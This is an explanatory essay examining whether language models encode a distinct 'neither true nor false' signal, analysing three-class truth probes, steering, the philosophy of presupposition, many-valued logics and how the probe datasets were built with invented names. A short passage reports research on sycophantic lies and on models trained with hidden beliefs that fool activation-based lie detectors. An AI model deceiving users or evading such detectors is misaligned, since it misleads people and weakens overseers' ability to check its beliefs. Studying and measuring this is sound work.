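# Do Language Models Carry a Third Internal Signal for Statements That Are Neither True nor False?

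## What "neither true nor false" can mean, and how it is looked for inside a model

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false using the numbers a language model computes while processing them. Researchers train such probes because a model's answers shift with the wording of a question and the opinion the user seems to hold, which makes them a poor guide to the information the model retains from training. Most truth probes have only two classes, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argued for a third, "neither". They trained three-class probes on sixteen open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and reported that these models carry a signal for statements that are neither true nor false, distinct from the signals for true and for false.

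If language models do carry a third signal for statements that are neither true nor false, a probe could separate the statements a model gets wrong from those it has no information about. But the third signal may not exist, or it may represent something else. To decide what would count as finding this signal, we need to know what a probe does and what "neither" means, which is the harder question.

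### One sentence inside a model

A language model reading "The city of Riga is in Latvia" first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call decoders. Llama-3-8B, one of their sixteen models, has 32 layers. At every layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. A sentence of *L* tokens therefore yields a table at each layer with *L* rows and usually thousands of columns, one for each number in the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Given "The city of Riga is in", a well-trained model gives "Latvia" a high probability.

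Activations depend on earlier tokens, not later ones. At the word "in", the activation may contain a lot of information about Riga, perhaps even that it is the capital of Latvia, but it cannot reflect whether the sentence is true, because the sentence could still end in "Estonia". The word "Latvia" completes the claim, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call this part of a statement the "actualized part".

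A linear probe computes one score from one activation:

score = **h** · **θ** + *b*

Here **h** is the activation, **θ** is a vector of the same length, and *b* is a single number. To compute the score, the probe multiplies each number in **h** by its counterpart in **θ**, adds up the products and adds *b*. It labels the statement "true" if the score is positive and "false" if it is negative. In a toy example with **h** = (2, 1), **θ** = (1, −1) and *b* = 0.5, the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the label is "true". The vector **θ** is the probe's direction, and moving an activation along it raises the score.

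To find **θ**, a researcher collects thousands of statements labeled true or false, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" (true) and "The city of Riga is in Estonia" (false). The researcher runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer, often only those of the last token. The simplest way to compute **θ** is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The researcher then tests the probe on statements not used to fit it.

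A good result on those new statements shows that something in the activations varies with the label, but it may not be truth. If the true statements named famous cities and the false ones obscure cities, a probe could score well by detecting fame. Fame would then be a confound, a property that varies with the label and that the probe may have learned instead of truth. Most doubts about a third signal are suspicions that the probe has learned a confound.

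There is also the possibility that the model computes the information and then makes no use of it. Steering is the usual test. One stops the model after "The city of Riga is in", adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation of the last token, and lets the model run on:

**h**′ = **h** ± *α***θ**

The number *α* sets the strength of the intervention. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare how the intervention changes the probability of the correct completion, "Latvia", with how it changes the probability of a random control completion of the same length. If both probabilities shift alike, the intervention has merely disturbed the model. If the probability of "Latvia" shifts by a different amount, the direction is somehow connected to the correct answer in particular.

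A two-way probe scores any text along a single direction, even a question or half-sentence. To add a third verdict, one can train three one-vs-all probes (is-true, is-false and is-neither), each of which separates one class from the other two. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad build their three-way probe, sAwMIL, from three such probes. Training the is-neither probe requires someone to decide which examples count as neither.

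### Three different things called "neither"

The sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use it to distinguish two labels that earlier work had treated as one: the label a researcher assigns from an atlas, and the label the model's own information would support. If a model learned almost nothing about Bissau in training, it has too little support for either the statement or its negation. This is an information gap in that model, and the sentence is still false. Another model may have plenty of information about Bissau, and more training can close the gap.

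"The present King of France is bald" presupposes a king, and France has none. Many philosophers conclude that the sentence lacks a truth value even when all the relevant facts are known, which is called a truth-value gap. Vague words like "bald" may also create such gaps. If a man's hair has thinned to a few strands, competent speakers may hesitate to call "He is bald" true or false, even if they know exactly how many hairs he has. Plural sentences about mixed groups, where some members fit the description and others don't, are another candidate. Some philosophers deny that borderline cases of baldness are truth-value gaps. They think baldness begins at an exact number of hairs, but that nobody can find out what it is. On their view, the borderline case is an information gap, though one that no amount of training would close.

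Some text is neither true nor false because it makes no claim, such as the question "Is the city of Riga in Latvia?" or the fragment "The city of Riga is in". One can usually recognise such text from its grammar or punctuation without knowing anything about Riga. So a probe that separated questions from statements would be weak evidence that a model registers the absence of a truth value, because the probe might only be detecting the question mark.

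Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad are not consistent about which of these they mean. Their formal definition concerns what information the model has. But their criteria for a good probe require it to assign neither "true" nor "false" to statements the model could not have learned and to statements that "inherently lack any truthfulness or falsehood". This is a reasonable requirement, but a model may not mark both kinds of statement in the same way. We can't know whether a probe trained on one kind works on the other without testing it.

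### Is a sentence about Staakess false?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated names of places that do not exist to get statements on which a model could have no information. In the sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", for example, both names are invented. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about whether sentences like this are neither true nor false.

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that sentences of this sort are false. A phrase such as "the present King of France" seems to refer to a man whom the sentence then describes. Russell thought this appearance was misleading and that the phrase disappears when the sentence is spelled out. "The father of Charles II was executed" means that one and only one person was father of Charles II and that person was executed. Likewise, "The present King of France is bald" means "There is exactly one present King of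 France, and he is bald". The first half is false, so the whole sentence is false. Russell insisted that it is "plainly false" rather than nonsense.

Russell's analysis applies in the same way to the sentence about Staakess. The sentence means that there is exactly one city of Staakess and that it is located in Marbate. There is no such city, so the sentence is false. Staakess is a name, and Russell was writing about descriptions, but Cohen (2008), in the lecture handout *Russell*, points out that Russell would count proper names as denoting phrases even though he leaves them off his list. *Le roi de France est-il chauve ?*, an article on the theory, applies Russell's view to fiction and concludes that "Sherlock Holmes is a bachelor" is false, even though readers of Conan Doyle may think it true.

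It seems that the present King of France must be either bald or not bald, yet he is neither among the things that are bald nor among the things that are not. Russell resolved this by distinguishing two readings of "The present King of France is not bald". The sentence is false if it means that there is a king and he has hair, but true if it means only that there is no bald present King of France. On Russell's theory, "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" can also be true if it merely denies the original sentence. Labelling both the plain and the negated sentence "neither" therefore departs from his theory.

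Strawson (1950), in *On Referring*, disputed this part of Russell's theory. According to a summary by the publisher Benjamins, he argued that someone who says "The King of France is wise" implies that there is such a king but does not assert it, and that if there is no king, what the speaker says has "no truth value at all". Russell treats the king's existence as part of what the speaker claims, so the claim is false if there is no king, whereas Strawson treats it as a condition for making any claim that could be true or false. On Strawson's view, since there is no city of Staakess, a speaker who tries to describe it has likewise said nothing that the map of Marbate could confirm or contradict.

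Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore take a side when they count "false" as an error for a sentence about invented places, since Russell would count it as the right answer. This choice can affect a model's score. For instance, they report that Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct overpredicts "false" when asked directly to classify statements. A follower of Russell would not count any of those answers that concern invented places as mistakes.

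They can avoid this dispute because they describe such statements as neither true nor false from the point of view of the model, which can be read as a remark about the model's information only. On that reading, it doesn't matter whether the sentence is actually false or has no truth value. But the reading requires that the model's information leave open whether Staakess exists. If a model's activations encode that the name is made up, then on Russell's analysis the model's information strongly supports denying the sentence, and there is no information gap.

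Russell came to think that the dispute mattered little. tenSmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, quotes his reply to Strawson that how to use the word "false" is "purely a verbal question". If he was right, no probe can settle it. If a model did carry a separate signal for sentences about things that do not exist, a follower of Strawson would call it a signal for the missing truth value, while a follower of Russell could accept every measurement and call it a signal for one way of being false, in which the sentence's subject does not exist.

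### A third value, or two separate records

Stephen Kleene's logic, from the mid-twentieth century, adds a third value, "undefined", to true and false. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of it as "an absence of information" that a formula is either true or false. The value therefore fits the information gap better than it fits Strawson's king. In Kleene's logic, the negation of an undefined statement is also undefined, so "Staakess is in Marbate" and "Staakess is not in Marbate" get the same value, just as both get the label "neither".

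A single third value can't distinguish missing information from contradictory information. One database might have no entry on where Staakess lies, while another has two entries that contradict each other. Neither settles the question. In the 1970s, Nuel Belnap worked out a logic that keeps these cases apart, for machines that must reason from incomplete or inconsistent information. It records separately whether there is support for a statement and whether there is support for its negation. Support for the statement alone gives "true", and support for the negation alone gives "false". Support for neither is a gap, and support for both is what logicians call a glut.

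Allen and colleagues applied this two-sided scheme to language models. They ask a model whether it can verify a statement and, in a separate prompt, whether it can refute it, taking a majority vote over repeated samples. The model could neither verify nor refute the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, since people differ over who discovered America. This gap hardly comes from a lack of information, but the two-sided record shows only that support is missing on both sides, not the reason it is missing.

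On test sets derived from two question benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, the two-sided procedure beat a one-sided baseline by about 6 percentage points of macro-F1, a score that gives each class equal weight. One drawback was lower coverage, because the procedure abstains when the record is inconsistent or empty. Gluts were not rare. When Allen and colleagues connected a model to a medication-safety knowledge base of 228 asserted and 712 inferred statements, the system flagged 92 gluts, including an inference that opioids are not addictive. These results concern what models answer when prompted and do not show how their activations are organised. They do show that distinguishing "no support for either" from "support for both" is useful in practice.

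### The definition by probabilities

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define their three classes by how strongly the model's information supports a statement and its negation. Write *K* for that information, which they call the model's "internal probabilistic knowledge", and *ζ* for a threshold. Then a statement *S* is

- true if P(*S* | *K*) ≥ *ζ*;
- false if P(not-*S* | *K*) ≥ *ζ*;
- neither if both probabilities are below *ζ*.

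The June 2025 version requires a threshold above 0.5. The 2026 version has separate thresholds for the statement and its negation, and each can be any value above 0 and up to 1. The definition can therefore count a statement as both true and false. For example, if both thresholds are 0.4 and a statement has probability 0.5, its negation also has probability 0.5, so both exceed their thresholds.

With both thresholds at 0.4, the third class is also empty. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(*S*) and P(not-*S*) add up to 1, so at least one of them is always 0.5 or more and passes its threshold. More generally, let *a* be the threshold on the statement and *b* the threshold on its negation. A statement with probability *p* is neither true nor false when 1 − *b* < *p* < *a*, which is possible only if *a* + *b* > 1. If the sum is 1 or less, some values of *p* make a statement both true and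 false. Requiring *a* + *b* > 1 would repair the 2026 definition and still allow unequal thresholds, such as 0.4 and 0.7.

That repair assumes that the two probabilities sum to 1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad deny this for language models. They count it among the "flawed assumptions" of earlier probing work, which took P(*S* | *K*) to equal 1 − P(not-*S* | *K*), as though a model had to treat whatever it cannot confirm as false. If they are right, the two quantities are better read as separate degrees of support, much like the two records of Belnap's scheme, than as probabilities in the textbook sense, since they can both be low or both be high.

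| Support for the statement | Support for its negation | Label with thresholds at 0.7 | Label with thresholds at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | true | true |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | neither | true and false |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | neither | neither |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | true and false | true and false |

With supports of 0.8 and 0.8, even the stricter 2025 threshold fails to separate the classes. Belnap's scheme, unlike the three-way scheme, has a category for that case. The table also shows two different situations under the label "neither". For "The next toss of this fair coin will land heads", the right values are 0.5 and 0.5, and a model can assign them with full information about fair coins. A statement about the city of Staakess might get 0.1 and 0.1. A probe with a single is-neither class has to treat these two statements the same way.

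The definition describes an information gap. Every line of it is relative to *K*, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the truth value of a neither statement cannot currently be determined for lack of information. But a truth-value gap could satisfy the same inequalities. A model with ample information about France might give equally little support to "The present King of France is bald" and "The present King of France is not bald" if it treats both as requiring a king. Both numbers would be low because the model has the information that France has no king, whereas for an unknown city they are low because the model lacks information.

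Nobody can look up P(*S* | *K*) for a real model, so in their experiments Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use labels in place of the probabilities. They take true and false statements from reference databases and build neither statements from invented names. The definition also allows for a model with no third signal. If support for a statement and support for its negation move in opposition, then "neither" is the middle of a single line running from false to true, and a probe with one direction could mark it off with two cut-off points. Only measurements on activations can support the further claim that a model has a separate direction for "neither".

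## The rival explanations and what each predicts about the activations

Before 2025, researchers disagreed about how many directions a model uses to separate true from false, and critics doubted that true-false probes had detected truth at all. Those disputes matter for the third signal because an is-neither probe could fail in most of the ways that true-false probes did.

### One axis, then two

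Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. They took a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", answered it both ways, and trained a probe to turn the activation of each version into a probability of being true. Call these probabilities *p*⁺ for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises

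(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when at least one of them is 0. If a probe returns 0.95 and 0.05, the loss is 0.0025. The loss is 0.25 for the coin toss values, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.65 for the unknown city values, 0.1 and 0.1, so training pushes the probe away from both forms of "neither". Burns and colleagues say the second term imposes the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false.

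Their probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for prompting the same models. Its accuracy also held up when they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which cut the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. This seemed to show that the probe had found information about what is true that the model's answers did not always reflect.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any yes-or-no property of the questions minimizes the loss equally well. If *p*⁺ is 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and *p*⁻ is 1 − *p*⁺, then both terms of the loss are zero. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and a substantial number of them sorted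 the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

Labels prevent that failure but allow another. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled affirmative sentences, and it failed on sentences containing "not". According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it. The same problem can arise without negation, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear to them, and among such statements "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed" and "verifiable".

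Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, acknowledge that their data cannot separate these properties. They did rule out a simpler confound, that the probe tracks how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the most probable country, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated city sentences, truth and probability correlated at −0.63. Probes trained only on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on some datasets like this one, while truth probes often generalized to new topics. Yet the probable-text direction was surprisingly effective for steering. Adding it to the activations of false statements moved LLaMA-2-13B's output 70% of the way to its output for true statements, compared with 85% for the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability nearly coincide in the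 sentences they used for steering.

The plotted activations did not quite fit a single axis. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false sentences about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for the same sentences with "not" added.

Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If **μ** is the average activation for the topic, then

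**h** ≈ **μ** + *t* **g** + *t* *n* **s**

Here **g** is a general truth direction, and **s** is a direction along which truth and falsehood swap places when "not" appears. Measured from **μ**, true affirmative statements lie at **g** + **s**, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction **g** + **s**. True negated statements lie at **g** − **s**, and the probe gives them the score

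(**g** + **s**) · (**g** − **s**) = |**g**|² − |**s**|²

If the two directions are equally long, the score is zero and the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If **s** is longer, the score is negative and the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

Both cases occur in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer for *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on plain city statements sorted the negated ones almost perfectly in reverse. At layer 7, **s** accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and **g** for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers **g** accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the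 two-dimensional picture captures a transitional stage in the model's processing. A probe's direction therefore describes only the layer it was trained on, and a third direction found at a single layer might also be transitional.

The second dimension that Bürger and colleagues describe captures only the effect of "not", so it does not represent "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad correctly cite their work as evidence that more than one axis is involved. But among sentences of one grammatical form, true and false still lie on a single line, on opposite sides of their average, **μ**. This would be true of any model, because the average of two equally large groups always lies halfway between them. An analysis of true and false statements alone cannot reveal a third class.

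### What became of universality and belief

Researchers still dispute whether one truth direction works for all subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent directions only in more capable models, where probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and short question answering. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred poorly between tasks and that their directions had little in common.

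Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that general and specialised directions coexist in the same model. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked on the other four. They almost completely failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Their AUROC on these lies was about 0.55, where AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random truthful item above a random untruthful one and 0.5 is guessing. But a probe trained on all of these kinds together, including sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. A probe's failure to transfer from one kind to another is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shared signal.

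Later results support the warning about belief more than the early optimism. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified in their written reasoning. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods. The team, which includes Lennart Bürger, first author of *Truth is Universal*, calls for training data in which truth is not correlated with other properties. An is-neither probe needs the same kind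 of data.

### Five explanations of a successful is-neither probe

If a probe can distinguish sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" from true and false sentences about real cities, at least five explanations are possible.

The older one-axis view may still hold, with statements labelled neither true nor false falling in the middle of a single scale of support. If so, an ordinary true-false probe should score these statements near its cut-off.

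The model may instead have one signal for "this has support" and another for "its negation has support", and both may be inactive for a statement that is neither true nor false. This is Belnap's two-record scheme applied to activations. A probe could learn to detect when both are inactive, even though the model would have no separate signal for "neither".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad favour a stronger claim, that the model produces a distinct pattern when it lacks support either way. It is unclear why training would create such a pattern, though there is a possible explanation for truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear with other true statements, and false with false. Separating the two helped the model predict what came next, and a linear truth direction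 emerged. Something similar could happen with invented places, since a story that mentions one invented town will probably mention another. But that would explain a signal for invention, which is different from a signal for missing information.

The probe may only be detecting unfamiliar names. "Riga" appears many times in the models' training data and "Staakess" never does, and this difference could easily show up in the activations. Looking only at the part that completes the statement doesn't rule this out, because "Marbate" is invented too. The section on how the statements were constructed covers the evidence on invented names.

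Finally, the probe may have learned some other difference that comes from how the sentences were written, such as their wording, length, spelling or topic. Bürger and colleagues found such differences even in carefully built true-false data. After they removed both **g** and **s** from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A supervised is-neither probe is trained on labels, so words like "banana" and "shed" placed at random will not mislead it. But if "banana" appeared only in the neither statements, the probe could use that word to identify them.

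These explanations make different predictions about texts outside the training data. "The oldest baker in Riga owns a dog" contains only familiar words, but no model is likely to have information about it. "The name Staakess begins with an S" contains an invented name and is plainly true. "The city of Riga and the country of Latvia" makes no claim.

| Explanation | Can one linear probe isolate "neither"? | The baker's dog | Staakess begins with S | Riga and Latvia, no claim |
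|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of one axis | no | neither | true | near neither |
| Both support signals absent | yes, unless the signals are exact opposites | neither | true | near neither |
| Separate signal for lack of support | yes | neither | true | away from neither |
| Unfamiliar names | yes | not neither | neither | not neither |
| Wording or topic | yes | depends on wording | depends on wording | depends on wording |

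The entries are idealised. A model may fail to work out that the sentence about the letter S is true, and a probe may respond to two of these things at once.

### What a single line allows

A linear probe's score changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so the score at any point between two others lies between their scores. If the is-neither probe gives negative scores to the average true statement and the average false statement, as it should, then it also gives a negative score to every point on the line between them, so no single linear probe can separate the middle of that line from both ends.

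If statements that are neither true nor false sat at one end of the true-false line, say beyond the true ones, an is-neither probe would work, but the is-true probe would fail because the true statements would be in the middle. So if all three one-vs-all probes succeed, the neither statements must lie off the line.

This argument applies only to the is-neither probe on its own. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad rescale the scores of their three probes and convert them to probabilities, with the largest rescaled score giving the largest probability. Let *x* be the position on a single axis, with false at −1, neither at 0 and true at 1. Suppose the rescaled scores are 4*x* for "true", −4*x* for "false" and a constant 2 for "neither". Then "true" has the highest score at *x* = 1 (4), "false" at *x* = −1 (4), and "neither" at *x* = 0 (2, against 0 for the other two). The combined probe labels all three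 classes correctly even though they lie on one line and the is-neither score carries no information. High three-way accuracy is therefore no evidence against a single axis.

When the is-neither probe succeeds by itself, the result counts against only the explanation in the first row of the table. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so almost any systematic difference between neither statements and the rest, even one in spelling, will move the neither statements off the line.

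### Why counting directions cannot settle it

It is tempting to train three probes, get three directions, and conclude that the model has three signals. But three points always lie in a common plane. Call the average activations **m**ₜ for true, **m**𝒻 for false and **m**ₙ for neither. With equally large classes, the mean-difference directions are

- true against the rest: **m**ₜ − (**m**𝒻 + **m**ₙ)/2
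- false against the rest: **m**𝒻 − (**m**ₜ + **m**ₙ)/2
- neither against the rest: **m**ₙ − (**m**ₜ + **m**𝒻)/2

The three directions sum to zero, because each class average appears once in full and twice with a factor of minus one half. The neither direction is therefore always the sum of the other two, reversed, and this would be true of any three classes. Three class averages can support at most two independent directions, and they would also give two if the third class differed only in its names. The rank of 2 that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report for their is-true and is-false directions is therefore compatible with every explanation that places neither statements off the line through the true and false averages.

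Counting directions can also overstate how many distinctions a model represents, because several directions can carry the same one. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were all at right angles to one another, and each separated true from false statements well in every domain.

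### How the third class turns the other two directions

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. If truth and falsehood were exact opposites, one would expect the is-true and is-false directions to have a cosine of −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad find a cosine above −1 and infer that the model does not encode true and false as opposites. This conclusion doesn't follow, as a simple example shows.

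Put the average true statement at (1, 0), the average false statement at (−1, 0) and the average neither statement at (0, *h*), with equally many statements in each class. By construction, true and false lie on a single axis, and *h* is how far the neither statements lie off it. The average of everything that isn't true is (−1/2, *h*/2), and the average of everything that isn't false is (1/2, *h*/2). The two directions are therefore

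- true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−1/2, *h*/2) = (3/2, −*h*/2)
- false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (1/2, *h*/2) = (−3/2, −*h*/2)

Their product is (*h*² − 9)/4, and each has squared length (*h*² + 9)/4, so

cosine = (*h*² − 9)/(*h*² + 9)

The cosine is −1 at *h* = 0, −0.5 at *h* = √3, 0 at *h* = 3 and 0.6 at *h* = 6. The line from false to true stays fixed throughout. The cosine rises because both probes must also exclude the neither statements, so both directions tilt away from those statements and towards each other. At *h* = √3 the three averages form an equilateral triangle, so any three equally distant classes would also give a cosine of −0.5.

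The cosine also depends on how many neither statements the researcher includes. If they make up a share *w* of "the rest", the formula becomes

cosine = (*w*²*h*² − (2 − *w*)²)/(*w*²*h*² + (2 − *w*)²)

In the datasets of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, *w* is about a quarter for the medical statements and almost three fifths for the word definitions, before any splitting or reweighting. If *h* = 3 for both, the cosine would be about −0.7 for the medical statements and about 0.2 for the definitions, even though the model represents truth the same way in both.

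This example is only an illustration, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use support vector machines, which draw the boundary from the statements closest to it rather than from class averages. Their directions need not add up to zero, and they depend on the shape of each class as well as its centre. But a support vector machine trained to separate true statements from the rest must also separate them from statements that are neither true nor false, so its direction should tilt in a similar way, though the numbers may differ. A better test would compare a direction fitted only to true and false statements with one fitted after adding the statements that are neither to the training data.

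Plain cosines have a further weakness, which Ying and colleagues measured. They trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and asked how well the angle between two probes predicted the result. The plain cosine accounted for 56% of the variation. A weighted version accounted for 98%:

cosine = **a**ᵀ**Σb** / (√(**a**ᵀ**Σa**) √(**b**ᵀ**Σb**))

Here **a** and **b** are the two directions, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which describes how much those activations vary in any direction. In their data, activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. Two probes can differ a great deal along the remaining dimensions and still classify every statement the same way, but the plain cosine gives those differences full weight.

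### The need for a fourth reference point

Suppose *h* = 3 and the neither statements are off the line for a reason related to support. The same three averages can still arise in two ways.

One explanation is that statements that are neither true nor false lack both support signals. In that case, the activations start at (0, 3), support for a statement adds (1, −3), and support for its negation adds (−1, −3). True statements end up at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and those that are neither stay at (0, 3). The other explanation is that a separate signal marks lack of support. The activations then start at (0, 0), support for a statement adds (1, 0), support for its negation adds (−1, 0), and lack of support adds (0, 3). The average for each kind of statement is the same under both explanations, so a probe based on these averages cannot show which one is correct, however accurate it is.

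The two explanations differ in where they place text that makes no claim, which should not set off any of these signals. Its activations should lie near (0, 3) if neither statements merely lack both support signals, and near (0, 0) if neither statements have a signal of their own. If claim-free text did lie near (0, 3), the two support signals would still have a large shared component to explain, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. This component would indicate whether the model has relevant information, regardless of whether that information points to true or false, and an is-neither probe would score higher as the component weakened.

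Suitable claim-free text is hard to find, because the question mark of a question or the last preposition of a fragment could change the activation by itself. The phrase "The city of Riga and the country of Latvia" ends in the same word as a true statement, but a model might encode where Riga is even when the text doesn't say so, which would move the phrase's activation towards those of true statements. A good test would use several kinds of claim-free text, some with real names and some with invented ones, and its result would be credible only if it held for all of them.

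Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method includes a rough version of this comparison. Their is-neither probe is trained to give low scores to the tokens before the completing part, so "The city of Staakess is located in" serves as claim-free text during training. But those tokens are mostly words like "city" and "in", while the completing part is usually a name, a disease or another noun, so a probe can tell them apart by the type of word.

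## Building the statements, and the problem of invented names

An is-neither probe may have learned only to recognize unfamiliar names or wording. How likely this is depends on how Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built their statements, and they describe the process in enough detail for others to check it.

### The three datasets

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built the true and false statements in City Locations from GeoNames, a geographical database, using only cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants. They chose 1,400 city names, half from the most populous cities and half from a random sample of the rest, and put them into the template "The city of [city] is located in [country]". They made the false statements by pairing cities with the wrong country.

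The Medical Indications statements come from DrugBank, a pharmaceutical database that describes in prose what each drug is for. Two programs picked out disease names in the first sentence of each description, and a disease counted only if both programs marked it. The statements follow the template "[drug] is indicated for the treatment of [disease]". Word Definitions uses the nouns from a 10% sample of the WordsAPI dictionary, in statements that one noun is another, is a type of another or is a synonym of another.

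Every template also has a negated form. Adding "not" switches a statement's label between true and false, but a neither statement keeps its label. About half the statements in each class are negated, so the word "not" doesn't predict the label.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Total | Share neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | 7,252 | 24% |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | 6,903 | 14% |
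| Word Definitions | 2,469 | 2,531 | 3,500 | 8,500 | 41% |

The medical counts come from *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), which reused the datasets. These counts add up to the total that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give in 2026. The class counts in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's 2025 version add up to only 6,523.

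Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use about 55% of the statements for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing. They keep each pair of names within one split, so a statement and its negation always stay together. Otherwise a probe might be tested on "The city of Riga is not located in Latvia" after training on the same sentence without "not".

Some of the true and false labels are doubtful. One statement labeled true places Lima in the United States, which is correct for Lima, Ohio, but a model may have far more evidence against it. The list of diseases for a drug can also be incomplete, because it comes from one sentence and includes only diseases that two programs agreed on, so a few "false" medical statements may be true. These errors make true and false statements harder to separate, while the neither statements may be too easy to separate from both.

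### Making the invented names

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented cities, countries, drugs, diseases and nouns that exist neither in the world nor in fiction, and argued that a model is highly unlikely to have learned anything about them. They could not easily identify real claims that a model had never learned, because most developers don't publish their training data, and even with the data there is no straightforward way to check what a model has retained. They also wanted to avoid existing benchmarks, which models may have seen in training, and statements written by other language models, which can introduce their own biases.

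The names come from a Markov chain, which builds a word piece by piece and picks each piece according to how often it follows the previous one in real names. If *a* and *b* are two pieces, the probability of moving from *a* to *b* is

T(*b* | *a*) = count(*a* → *b*) / Σₓ count(*a* → *x*)

where the sum runs over every piece *x* that ever follows *a*.

Suppose the real names are Riga, Rimini and Lima, and the pieces are overlapping pairs of letters. "Ri" is followed by "ig" in Riga and "im" in Rimini, each with probability 1/2. "Im" is followed by "mi" in Rimini and "ma" in Lima, also with probability 1/2 each. Two of the three names begin with "ri", so the chain produces "Rima" with probability 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. It produces "Limini" with the same probability, and the rest of the time it reproduces one of the three originals. Rima is a real village in the Italian Alps, so generated names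 need checking.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three-letter pieces, except for countries, where they used two-letter pieces. They generated 500 city names and removed those they found in GeoNames, including its lists of alternative names, which left 310. They then searched Google for the word "city" followed by each remaining name and dropped the name if the results contained a city that differed by only one or two characters, which left 219.

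| Invented names | Generated | Left after checks against databases or software | Left after web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |
| Nouns | 4,000 | 3,305 | no web search |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also added words such as "Republic of" or "West" to a randomly chosen quarter of the country names. Finally, they paired invented cities with invented countries at random, did the same for drugs and diseases and for pairs of nouns, and put the pairs into the usual templates.

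### What every neither statement has in common

Every "neither" statement in these datasets has two invented names, and every true or false statement has two real ones. The rule "if the names are invented, answer neither" is therefore never wrong, and it requires no information about truth or support.

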